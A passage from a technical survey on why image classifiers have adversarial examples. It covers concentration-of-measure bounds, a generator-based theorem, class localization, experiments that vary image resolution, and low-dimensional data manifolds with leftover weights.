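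A 96 by 96 colour image has n = 27,648 coordinates. With γ = 0.0001, a typical coordinate changes by 1% of its range, and the whole perturbation has length 1.66. The exponential is then about 0.00017, and dividing it by 10.4 gives 0.000016. If U = 1, at most one image in 62,000 is safe.

In practice U has to be larger than 1. If every class filled the whole cube evenly, nobody could tell the classes apart, and most of the guaranteed failures would be ordinary mistakes. Ten classes of equal size that don't overlap need a U of at least 10, and even at U = 10, at most one image in 6,200 is safe.

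The number of dimensions, n, appears in the second formula but not in the first. With U = 1 and a perturbation of length 1, the bound is 99.3% for any n. A larger n strengthens the guarantee only if the change allowed per coordinate stays fixed, so that the total length grows as √n.

The choice of distance matters even more. The bound for ℓ∞ attacks has the same formula, where ε is the largest change to any coordinate. At the usual limit of 8/255, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the cube nearly attain the bound, so a better proof couldn't improve it much. Their theorem is more useful for attacks that change only a few coordinates, but by any amount. An attacker who may change k of the n values succeeds, or finds the image already misclassified, with probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). For n = 3,072 and U = 1, changing 150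 values makes this probability at least 99.87%. The number of changes needed for a given probability grows as √n, so it becomes a smaller share of the image as n increases.

### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into an image, rather than assuming anything about density in the cube. Each number follows a bell curve, and the generator is smooth, meaning that changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t.

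Because each list produces one image, a classifier that labels images also labels lists. The lists follow a d-dimensional bell curve, which has the same concentration property as a high-dimensional sphere. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, the share that change label within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on how long the images are, and we can rescale them so that their typical length is about √d. If L = 1 and d = 100, the distance is 2 and the images are about 10 long, so a change of 20% is enough. If L is still 1 but d = 10,000, the images are about 100 long, so a change of 2% is enough.

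The dimension in this theorem is d, the number of inputs to the generator. The number of pixels doesn't appear, so a generator with 100 inputs gives the same guarantee whether its images have 3,072 values or 150,528, if the ratio of L to the typical length of the images stays the same.

The theorem also offers a partial explanation of transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, then for nearly as many images as before, some small perturbation fools both. The guaranteed share drops by only 2δ, so with 1% disagreement it is still 81% at a distance of 2L. This shows that shared adversarial examples exist, but not that an attacker who looks for one on the first classifier will find one that works on the second, or that both classifiers will give the same wrong answer, as trained networks often do.

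The theorem covers every classifier, including people. Fawzi and colleagues therefore argue that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional. For example, a generator that jumps from one class to another isn't smooth, and the theorem sets no useful limit on how robust a classifier of its images can be.

### Changing the answer and reaching an error

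Under the two theorems so far, an altered image can count as adversarial even if the classifier labels it correctly. Fawzi and colleagues require only that the prediction change, while Shafahi and colleagues require that the new prediction differ from the class of the original image. Even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples under either definition, so their existence doesn't always mean the classifier is at fault.

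In 2018, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody used the strictest definition, which counts an altered image as adversarial only if the classifier's new answer is wrong for that image. Their theorem, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it, covers any imperfect classifier on any distribution with strong enough concentration, such as points spread evenly through the cube.

If a set covers at least half of the cube's volume, the fraction of the cube more than ε away from it is at most exp(−πε²), which is 1% when ε is about 1.21. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the cube wrong. Then the points within 1.21 of an error must cover at least half of the cube. If they didn't, the remaining points would cover more than half, and less than 1% of the cube would be more than 1.21 away from them. But every error is that far from them, and the errors make up 1% of the cube. Applying the bound again,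 to the set of points within 1.21 of an error, shows that 99% of the cube is within 2.42 of an error, whatever the number of dimensions n. For comparison, two random points are typically 68 apart when n = 27,648.

As on the spheres, reducing the classifier's error rate helps little unless the rate reaches zero. At an error rate of one in a million, 99% of points are still within a distance of 3.31 from an error.

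Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same two steps to prove that, in the cube, an attacker can also choose which wrong label the classifier gives. If each of ten labels covers a tenth of the cube, expanding any label's region by a distance of 0.86 makes it cover half the cube. Reaching a chosen label therefore adds at most about 0.86 to the distance, and this addition doesn't grow with n. The proof uses the same peak density U as the theorem for untargeted attacks, so it applies to photographs only if that theorem does.

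### How close do trained networks come to the limits?

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with networks of the time. They trained a generator with 100 inputs on CIFAR-10, estimated how smooth it was, and calculated the distance within which at least a quarter of the images must change label. They then attacked several classifiers and measured that distance for attacks that had to produce another image from the generator and for attacks that could change the image in any way.

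| CIFAR-10 | Another generated image | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem's upper limit | 10% | 10% |
| VGG network | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The distances are percentages of an image's typical length. For unrestricted attacks, the ordinary networks were several hundred times more fragile than the theorem requires, and the adversarially trained one was 50 times more fragile. The theorem allows robustness of 10%, so it can't explain why a network has only 0.02%. On photographs of house numbers, the theorem's limit was 36% and the most robust network reached 1.4%.

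The gap doesn't show how much robustness is available, because the limit may be too high. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their smoothness estimate is pessimistic. When they measured distance between lists instead of images, a measure that doesn't depend on smoothness, the limit was only about four to six times what the CIFAR-10 networks achieved. Robust networks have also improved since 2018.

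Real photographs also differ from generated ones. If a generator only approximates the real distribution, the theorem still sets an upper limit on the average distance to a label change, but that limit increases by the approximation error.

The theorem about imperfect classifiers applies to photographs only if every set that holds, say, 1% of them grows quickly when extended to include nearby images. To test this, researchers look for the set that grows most slowly. If they find one that stays far from most images, concentration doesn't force a classifier with that error rate to have errors close by. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such a set for MNIST, and it lay much further from the average digit than an ordinary network's errors did.

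Mahloujifar and co-workers in 2019, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans in 2021, made such estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found that the measured concentration leaves room for classifiers more robust than the trained ones. This kind of search can show that a harmless error set exists, but not that any training method would produce a classifier with it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues add that these estimates used only small images, so they don't show how concentration changes as the same pictures gain pixels.

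*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that looks more favourable to the theorems. The experiment tested a concentration theorem on MNIST, although the digits may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and robustness dropped suddenly as the perturbations grew. The theorems predict a sudden drop because the share of safe points falls steeply with distance. But any classifier whose boundary is about equally far from most images, whatever the reason, would show the same drop, so it is weak evidence for concentration.

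### Robustness requires localized classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Their images lie inside a ball of radius 1. An image is safe from perturbations of length ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. All the safe images of a class therefore fit into what remains of that region after its boundary moves inwards by ε.

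In high dimensions, this removes nearly all of the volume. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a standard result about how volumes combine, implies that at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region remains, which is less than e^(−nε). For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about four parts in 10¹⁴. If the classifier is robust on nearly all images, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n, and if the classes are equally common, this must be true of every class.

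Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localized". In the cube, localization and concentration of measure are close to opposites, because the first theorem guarantees adversarial examples when classes are spread out, and a localized class is not spread out.

Localization alone doesn't make a task robust, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also well separated. Suppose nearly all of each class lies in its own set, and hardly any of it comes within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then give each set's label to everything within ε of that set. The extended sets barely conflict, so a perturbation of length ε rarely changes the answer. This half of the proof relies on the separation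 and doesn't involve n.

They also built an example on the sphere where the earlier guarantee fails. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its members' distances from P are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. This makes the class's density infinite at P, so U is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. The other class fills the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary separating the two classes is accurate and robust. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across it. Almost all of the other class is near the equator, too far away to be pushed across. If the two classes are equally common, the attacker succeeds on about 5% of inputs, however large n is.

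The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but in general gives no way to find it, and finding it could be very difficult. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but it can't be found by any efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns only from averages over the data.

Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized, because people classify them well, though not perfectly, even after small perturbations. This inference depends on human robustness, which is harder to test than a network's.

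### Measuring how much of the cube images fill

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly. They used three sets of images: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and synthetic images classed by the program that made them. They shrank every image to several sizes, so that the content stayed the same while n changed.

For each class they fitted a box around all the images and calculated its volume. They first rotated the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the images vary most, since a box aligned with the pixels would contain a lot of empty space. The volume is the product of the n side lengths, and the shrinkage rate λ is defined by

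volume = e^(−λn).

A rate of zero means that the box is as large as the whole cube. The average rate for the vegetable seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) fell from 0.45 to 0.054 of a pixel's full range.

| Shrinkage rate λ | Class average, 32 × 32 | Class average, 96 × 96 | All images, 32 × 32 | All images, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
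| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic images | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

At 96 by 96 pixels, a box around images from every class accounts for about 80% of the rate for seeds and 90% for synthetic images, so most of the shrinkage comes from features shared by all the images in a set. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and more so at higher resolution, so images in every class vary little in the directions that correspond to fine detail. A high rate shows that the images aren't random noise. It is much weaker evidence of how compact one class is compared with the others, and it doesn't measure the distance between classes.

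### Putting the rate into the bound

If a class fits in a box of volume e^(−λn), its peak density U must be at least e^(λn). With that value of U, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ)).

For the seeds at 96 by 96, λn is about 80,456. With γ = 0.0001, πnγ is still 8.7, as in the example with U = 1. The probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example is then at least 1 − 10³⁴⁹³⁷. This lower bound is negative, so it gives no information about the probability.

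The theorem is informative only when πγ is about as large as λ. At the lowest rate for the seeds, λ = 0.80, every coordinate would typically have to change by about half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. At λ = 2.91, the change would be 96% of the range. The attacks in the same study typically needed a γ between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated that images might lie on a surface with no volume, which would make U infinite. They suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel, so that the class fills some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This makes U finite, but the bound still guarantees nothing. If the noise moves each pixel by up to 0.01 either way, a class on a surface of few dimensions still has a shrinkage rate of about 3.9. The exponent πγ would have to exceed that rate, but it can't exceed 3.14 because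 no coordinate can change by more than 1.

### How far to trust the measurement

The box method needs more images than dimensions. Otherwise the box has no width in some directions, so its volume is zero and λ is infinite. The seed set has 300 originals per class, which can vary in at most 299 directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered copies of each original by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, to get at least 30,000 images per class.

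Without these altered copies, nearly 99% of the box's 27,648 directions at 96 by 96 pixels would have had no width. The widths measured at this size therefore mostly reflect the choice of alterations, and a different choice would have given a different rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the copies as a numerical device that doesn't faithfully sample the class.

The number of images also affects the trend. There are about ten images per dimension at 32 by 32 but barely more images than dimensions at 96 by 96, and a sample that small makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. If the images were independent draws from a many-dimensional bell curve, this would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 by 32 and 0.4 at 96 by 96. That is a modest part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91, but the images are altered copies of 300 pictures and far from independent, so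 the real effect could be larger. It is therefore less certain that the volume shrinks faster than exponentially than that it is small.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because a class probably fills only a small, curved part of its box. Its true volume would then be smaller than the box's, and its true rate would be higher.

Correcting these errors would not make the bound guarantee anything for real images. In the example with n = 27,648 and γ = 0.0001, the bound guarantees something only if U is below about 62,000, which requires λ below 0.0004. For λ to be that low, the measured rate would have to be too high by a factor of about 7,000. The typical side of the box would have to be more than 99.96% of a pixel's full range, and the pictures would have to be nearly as varied as static.

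### What remains of the theorems

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that localization undermines the concentration theorems in general. It clearly undermines the one that depends on peak density, but the other two can hold for data with no volume. The inner sphere of Gilmer and colleagues has zero volume in its 500-dimensional space, so it is as localized as a class can be, and a robust classifier for it exists. The cap theorem still limits how far away an imperfect classifier's errors can be. Images from a generator with 100 inputs also lie on a surface with no volume, and the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues still applies to them.

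The gap in the earlier measurements is evidence against using those two theorems to explain the errors of real networks. Small images don't seem concentrated enough to force errors as close as those found in trained networks, and the limit from the generator is too loose to explain why networks fail at a tiny fraction of it.

All three theorems are valid, but no one has shown that photographs meet their assumptions closely enough to make adversarial examples of the observed size unavoidable. It doesn't follow that they are avoidable, because a robust classifier is certain to exist only if the classes are well separated, and a box around each class doesn't measure separation. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability ill-posed because every dataset has some limit on robustness, that limit depends on the attacker's strength and the choice of distance, and nobody knows the exact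 distribution of real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to test for real images, so they attacked trained networks at several resolutions.

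## The same pictures at higher resolution

Resizing a photograph changes the number of dimensions, n, without changing what the picture shows, so it is the most direct test of whether more dimensions make attacks easier. Experiments since 2016 have produced conflicting results, partly because the networks differed and partly because of how perturbations are measured. Resizing can make the same perturbation larger by one measure and smaller by another.

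### Enlarged digits

Tanay and Griffin ran an early test to support their objection that an attack's effect matters only relative to the ordinary score. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, added slight noise to every pixel at both sizes, and trained a linear classifier on each set. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. The large digits had 51 times as many pixels, but the typical change per pixel (the length divided by the square root of the number of pixels) barely changed, from 0.164 to 0.155, and the altered digits looked equally damaged at both sizes.

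In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that the best possible classifier can then withstand ℓ2 perturbations exactly b times as long. The factor is at least b because a classifier can average each block and classify the result as a small digit. Averaging b² pixels shrinks a perturbation to at most 1/b of its length, so the attacker has to start with one at least b times as long. The factor can't exceed b because an attacker can take a perturbation that works on small digits and copy each change across its block, which makes the perturbation exactly b times as long.

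The task is therefore equally hard at every size if the perturbation can grow with the width of the image. Yet networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the digits grew, even in ℓ2 distance. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem allows. The length of the perturbations they withstood roughly doubled from 28 by 28 digits to 56 by 56, and roughly doubled again at 112 by 112. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the decline under ordinary training came from a weakness of the training, not from the number of dimensions.

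They also compared two tasks with nearly the same number of inputs. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 inputs and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so most of the difference in vulnerability between these two datasets must come from the pictures.

### A prediction from the starting weights

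*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* traces the decline to the random weights a network has before training. The usual method draws each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. In a linear classifier, such weights make an attack's effect grow as √n, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in deep networks.

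The rate at which the output changes with one pixel is a sum over all the routes from that pixel through the network. In a fully connected network whose hidden layers have h₁, h₂, … units, there are h₁ × h₂ × … such routes. Each ReLU is on about half the time, which cancels the 2 in the variance, so the average squared contribution of one route is about

1/(n × h₁ × h₂ × …).

Adding up the routes cancels the layer widths and leaves 1/n. The output therefore changes with a typical pixel at a rate of about 1/√n, whatever the number and width of the layers. An attacker who changes all n pixels by ε in the right directions moves the output by about n × ε/√n = ε√n.

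The rule also holds for convolutional networks, but not for average pooling, a layer that replaces a patch of values with their mean. Its weights are fixed at 1 divided by the patch size, which is smaller than a typical random weight. In theory, if a network shrank its input to a single position only by averaging, its vulnerability before training would not depend on n. In a test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, trained networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that shrank the image in other ways, though less so than the theory predicted.

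To test whether the rule still held after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained a separate network for each size, kept the number of weights the same, and spread out the convolutions so that each one covered the same part of the picture. The attacks could change each value by at most 0.08% of its range, which is a fifth of one level in an 8-bit file. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. On test images, the sum of the absolute rates of change, which determines how far such an attack can move the loss, still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it.

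On the training images, the same sum shrank during training and stopped depending on n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to go back to behaving as they did before training.

Adversarial training weakened the dependence on n and, when strong enough, removed it. The networks could then reach the same combinations of accuracy and robustness at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 by 32. Accuracy began to fall only when the dependence had nearly disappeared.

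Copied pixels add no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, this time shrinking them from 256 by 256 pixels. Vulnerability depended on n in much the same way. But adversarial training achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. The extra pixels gave the attacker more values to change, but they also held detail that a robust classifier could use.

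In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) reach a compatible conclusion from a theorem about trained two-layer networks. They expect a network to be more vulnerable if it is trained on images whose higher resolution adds no useful detail.

### One network at several sizes

When a new network is trained for each image size, a difference in robustness could come from the number of pixels or from the training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports a test without retraining. The networks were adversarially trained on 224 by 224 photographs, with attacks that could change each colour value by at most 4/255, and then classified the same test photographs at other sizes. All of them were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels a side, which is larger than the training size.

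The table gives the results for one of the largest networks. The "share that survives" is the robust accuracy divided by the accuracy without an attack, which corrects for the accuracy a network gains just from having sharper pictures.

| Pixels a side | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Share that survives | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 72% | 29.5% | 40% |
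| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 74% | 30.4% | 40% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 75% | 31.0% | 40% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 74% | 29.8% | 38% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 73% | 27.9% | 36% |

Going from 192 to 256 pixels a side gives the network 78% more inputs, and the attacker may change each of them by the full amount, yet the network becomes slightly more robust. Above 256 pixels a side, the attacker gains more than the network does, especially at the larger limit. For ℓ2 attacks whose length grows with the width of the image, the gains from higher resolution were marginal. More pixels therefore don't always make a network easier to fool, at least over this narrow range and for adversarially trained networks.

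### 192 networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of resolution. They shrank the sets of seed, food and AI-generated images from their localization measurements to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000.

They used four network designs. Three were convolutional (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50), and the fourth added a small classifier to CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI. Each design had four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one that first cleaned up the image with JPEG compression, and one that first cleaned it up with a denoising network. With three image sets and four resolutions, that makes 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

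The attack followed the gradient in small steps, with no effective limit on the total change, and stopped as soon as the network mislabeled the image. This gave an estimate of the smallest mean squared change that would fool the network on each image. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported the mean squared change that was large enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

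When the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated images. For food and generated images, it fell for every combination of design and defence.

### Smaller changes, longer distances

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high-resolution images consistently require smaller perturbations. That is true of the mean squared change, but it isn't always true of the ℓ2 distance. To convert one to the other, multiply the mean squared change by n and take the square root. Here are the results for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on food, the most robust network for that task at every resolution:

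| Pixels a side | n | Mean squared change | Typical change per value | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 0.012 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 0.0093 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 0.0075 | 5.2 |

The mean squared change falls by a factor of 5.6. Its square root, the typical change per value, falls by a factor of only 2.4, from about four and a half levels of an 8-bit file to about two. The ℓ2 distance rises by a factor of 2.6.

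Which unit to use depends on the claim:

- For how visible a perturbation is, the typical change per value is the better guide. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the average squared pixel value of a natural image hardly depends on its resolution, so a fixed change per value keeps the same strength relative to the picture. The match with human vision is rough, because the eye is less sensitive to very fine patterns.
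- For claims about distances in the space of images, including the theorems that use ℓ2 distance, the ℓ2 distance itself is the right unit. The food images offer no sign that errors move closer as n grows. They are further away at 400 pixels than at 64.
- For an attacker who may change each value by at most 8/255, neither figure gives the answer, because both average over the whole image and say nothing about the largest single change.

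Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of pixels by 39, so the ℓ2 distance falls only if the mean squared change falls by more than a factor of 39. The √n rule predicts a fall by a factor of exactly 39 if the score that the attacker has to overcome stays the same size. For food, the mean squared change fell by a factor of between 5 and 28 for all 16 combinations of design and defence. Those networks became more vulnerable per pixel, but more slowly than the √n rule predicts.

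The results for the generated images differed between networks. For EfficientNet and CLIP, the factor was between 6 and 26, so the ℓ2 distance rose with every defence. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, it was between 39 and 342, and the ℓ2 distance fell in seven of eight cases and stayed level in the other. For example, with adversarial training, MobileNet's distance fell from 0.93 to 0.32, while EfficientNet's rose from 0.65 to 0.85. The networks classified the same images at the same resolutions, so the difference must come from the networks or their training.

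### Choosing the wrong label

The unit also matters for targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that these attacks also became easier with resolution, and that in practice they could succeed for any pair of true and chosen labels. For food, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 pixels a side and 2.6 times at 400. For seeds the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3, while for generated images it fell and then rose to 3.9.

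They read the shrinking gap between the two kinds of attack as agreement with their theorem, which limits the extra ℓ2 distance needed to reach a chosen label to an amount that doesn't grow with n. In ℓ2 distance, however, the gap widened from 1.7 to 3.2 for food and from 0.8 to 1.2 for generated images, and narrowed only for seeds, from 2.7 to 2.3. For food, with 30 labels of equal volume, the theorem's limit is about 1.0. These results don't support the theorem, but they don't refute it either, because it compares guaranteed distances rather than measured ones and real images don't meet its assumptions.

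### What else changes with the pixels

A larger copy of a photograph contains fine detail that the smaller copy lacks, so the 2026 networks didn't all learn from the same information. This may matter most for the generated images. The networks had to identify which program made each image, and these programs probably leave faint traces in the fine texture. A network that relies on many such traces resembles the linear classifier with 10,000 weak inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggest that resolution has a stronger effect where classification depends on weak cues. But new detail can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary networks became more vulnerable even when researchers only copied pixels.

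The convolutional networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and each design used the same starting weights at all four resolutions. The textures these weights detect look different at different scales, so the weights may have suited some resolutions better than others.

The adversarial training may have been weaker per pixel at high resolution. It built each training example in at most 200 steps, with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, the whole perturbation could be no longer than 2. That allows a typical change of 0.018 per value at 64 pixels a side but only 0.0029 at 400. The undefended networks also became easier to fool, so weaker training can't explain the trend by itself.

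Networks at low resolution also usually made more mistakes before any attack, and the attack results leave out the images they got wrong. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues counted those mistakes too, the high-resolution networks could be more accurate under very small perturbations, even though their accuracy fell sooner as the perturbations grew.

CLIP looks like the cleanest test because it always receives images resized to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. The undefended CLIP classifier still followed the trend. As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change needed to fool it fell by a factor of 6.5 for food, 10 for seeds and 26 for generated images. The interpretation depends on whether the attack altered the images before or after resizing, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't specify.

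If the attack came after resizing, the attacker always controlled the same 150,528 values, so the number of dimensions can't explain the trend. In that case, the likely cause is that images resized from larger originals were sharper.

If the attack came before resizing, the attacker controlled only 12,288 values at the lowest resolution, and enlarging the image spread each change smoothly over neighbouring pixels. A higher resolution therefore allowed the attacker more kinds of change. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports such an effect in networks that detect images from unfamiliar classes. Attacks were harder when the attacker could alter only a small image, which was then enlarged to the network's fixed input size, than when the attacker could alter the enlarged image directly.

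Even so, the attacker has little to gain this way once the image is larger than 224 by 224. For CLIP, the mean squared change still fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 between 256 and 400 pixels a side, but the number of pixels grew by a factor of 2.4. The perturbation's ℓ2 length therefore stayed about the same, between 3% shorter and 16% longer. Much of the fall in mean squared change could be the same total change averaged over more pixels.

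Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call their results strong evidence of a curse of dimensionality but don't identify its cause, which could be high-dimensional geometry itself, the distribution of real images, or the design of deep networks. For images enlarged by copying pixels, neither of the first two can be the cause, because a classifier that averages each block of copied pixels loses no accuracy or robustness as n grows. For photographs that gain real detail, the data and the network's response to them change together, and none of these experiments separates the effects of the two changes.

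## Data that fills few of the available dimensions

Even without copied pixels, photographs at any resolution may have many dimensions that carry no new information, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and objects have regular shapes. Many researchers therefore think that images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Haldar and colleagues estimated the manifold's dimension by three methods and got between 13 and 38 for MNIST, where n = 784, and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072.

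This suggests a geometric explanation in which the vulnerability comes from the unused dimensions rather than the total number of dimensions. Training examples determine how a classifier behaves along the manifold but don't constrain it elsewhere, so an attacker can find errors by moving an image off the manifold. A perturbation is on-manifold if the altered image stays on the manifold and off-manifold if it doesn't. The codimension is n minus the manifold's dimension, and for CIFAR-10 it would be more than 3,000.

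### Ten useful inputs among thousands

Suppose a linear model has n inputs, but only the first ten are ever nonzero in the data. Each weight starts at a random value, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1. Gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights or subtracts them. Since the training inputs are zero after the tenth coordinate, the other n − 10 weights keep their starting values. These weights don't affect the output on ordinary data, because each one is multiplied by zero.

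If training gives the ten useful weights a combined length of 1 and a typical input has a score of 3, an attacker who stays within the ten dimensions has to move the input by 3 to reach the decision boundary. The unused weights have a combined length of about 0.1 × √(n − 10), so an attacker who changes only the unused dimensions has to move the input by about 30/√(n − 10).

| Inputs (n) | Length of unused weights | Distance along unused directions | Distance if starting weights have standard deviation 1/√n |
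|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

With n = 10,000, the shortest attack has length 0.3, about a tenth the length of one confined to the dimensions the data fills. Random noise of the same length typically moves the score by 0.03, or 1% of the change the attacker needs. So in this example, as in real classifiers, adversarial perturbations are small and random noise of the same size is harmless.

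The last column uses the more common rule for starting weights, which makes them smaller as n grows. The ℓ2 distance then stays at about 3 once most of the dimensions are unused. An attacker with a per-coordinate limit still benefits from a larger n, because the change needed per coordinate falls from about 0.12 when n = 1,000 to about 0.04 when n = 10,000.

Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, easily removes this weakness. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Fitting the data restores the useful weights but not the unused ones. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, then after 5,000 steps the unused weights have shrunk to 0.7% of their starting size, and the distance to the boundary along those directions has grown from 0.30 to about 45. Starting a linear model with all its weights at zero also works.

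### Leftover weights in neural networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a network with one hidden layer. Their data lie on a flat subspace, and training changes only the first layer of weights. The part of each unit's weights that points away from the subspace never changes. With the usual starting weights, the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

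√(share of units that are on × share of dimensions that are unused ÷ 2).

If half the units are on and nearly all the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.5, whether n is a thousand or a million. In effect, training leaves the network random in the unused dimensions.

A long gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that one exists. The same direction works for every input on the subspace, and only the sign and length of the perturbation depend on the input. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it covers networks with up to about 200 units. The proof also allows a long perturbation. When a quarter of the units are both active and useful to the attacker, the allowed length is about 45 times the network's score, which is short only compared with very long inputs.

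Weight decay and smaller starting weights reduce the gradient here too. In an experiment with a three-layer network, Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 32 dimensions and then divided the starting weights of the first layer by various factors. Smaller starting weights moved the boundary further away for unrestricted attacks and for attacks in the unused directions, but made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 dimensions.

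Haldar and colleagues object that leftover weights matter only because training stops early. With the usual loss functions, the useful weights keep growing for as long as training continues, while the leftover ones stay the same size. This raises the scores and moves the boundary farther from the data along the unused directions. The argument is correct in the limit, but the growth is extremely slow. Under the logistic loss, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so at a constant step size, reaching a score of 30 takes roughly 500 billion times as long as reaching a score of 3. A network trained for a realistic time without weight decay could therefore still be vulnerable along the unused directions.

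### Directions in which images vary a little

Real images don't leave any large set of dimensions completely unused. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 500 times smaller than that of the top 98, which account for 90%. Training does change the weights along these low-variance directions, but in a linear model, gradient descent learns at a rate roughly proportional to the variance, so it may have made little progress along them by the time training ends. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) therefore defines on- and off-manifold directions by their variance and links vulnerability to this uneven rate of learning.

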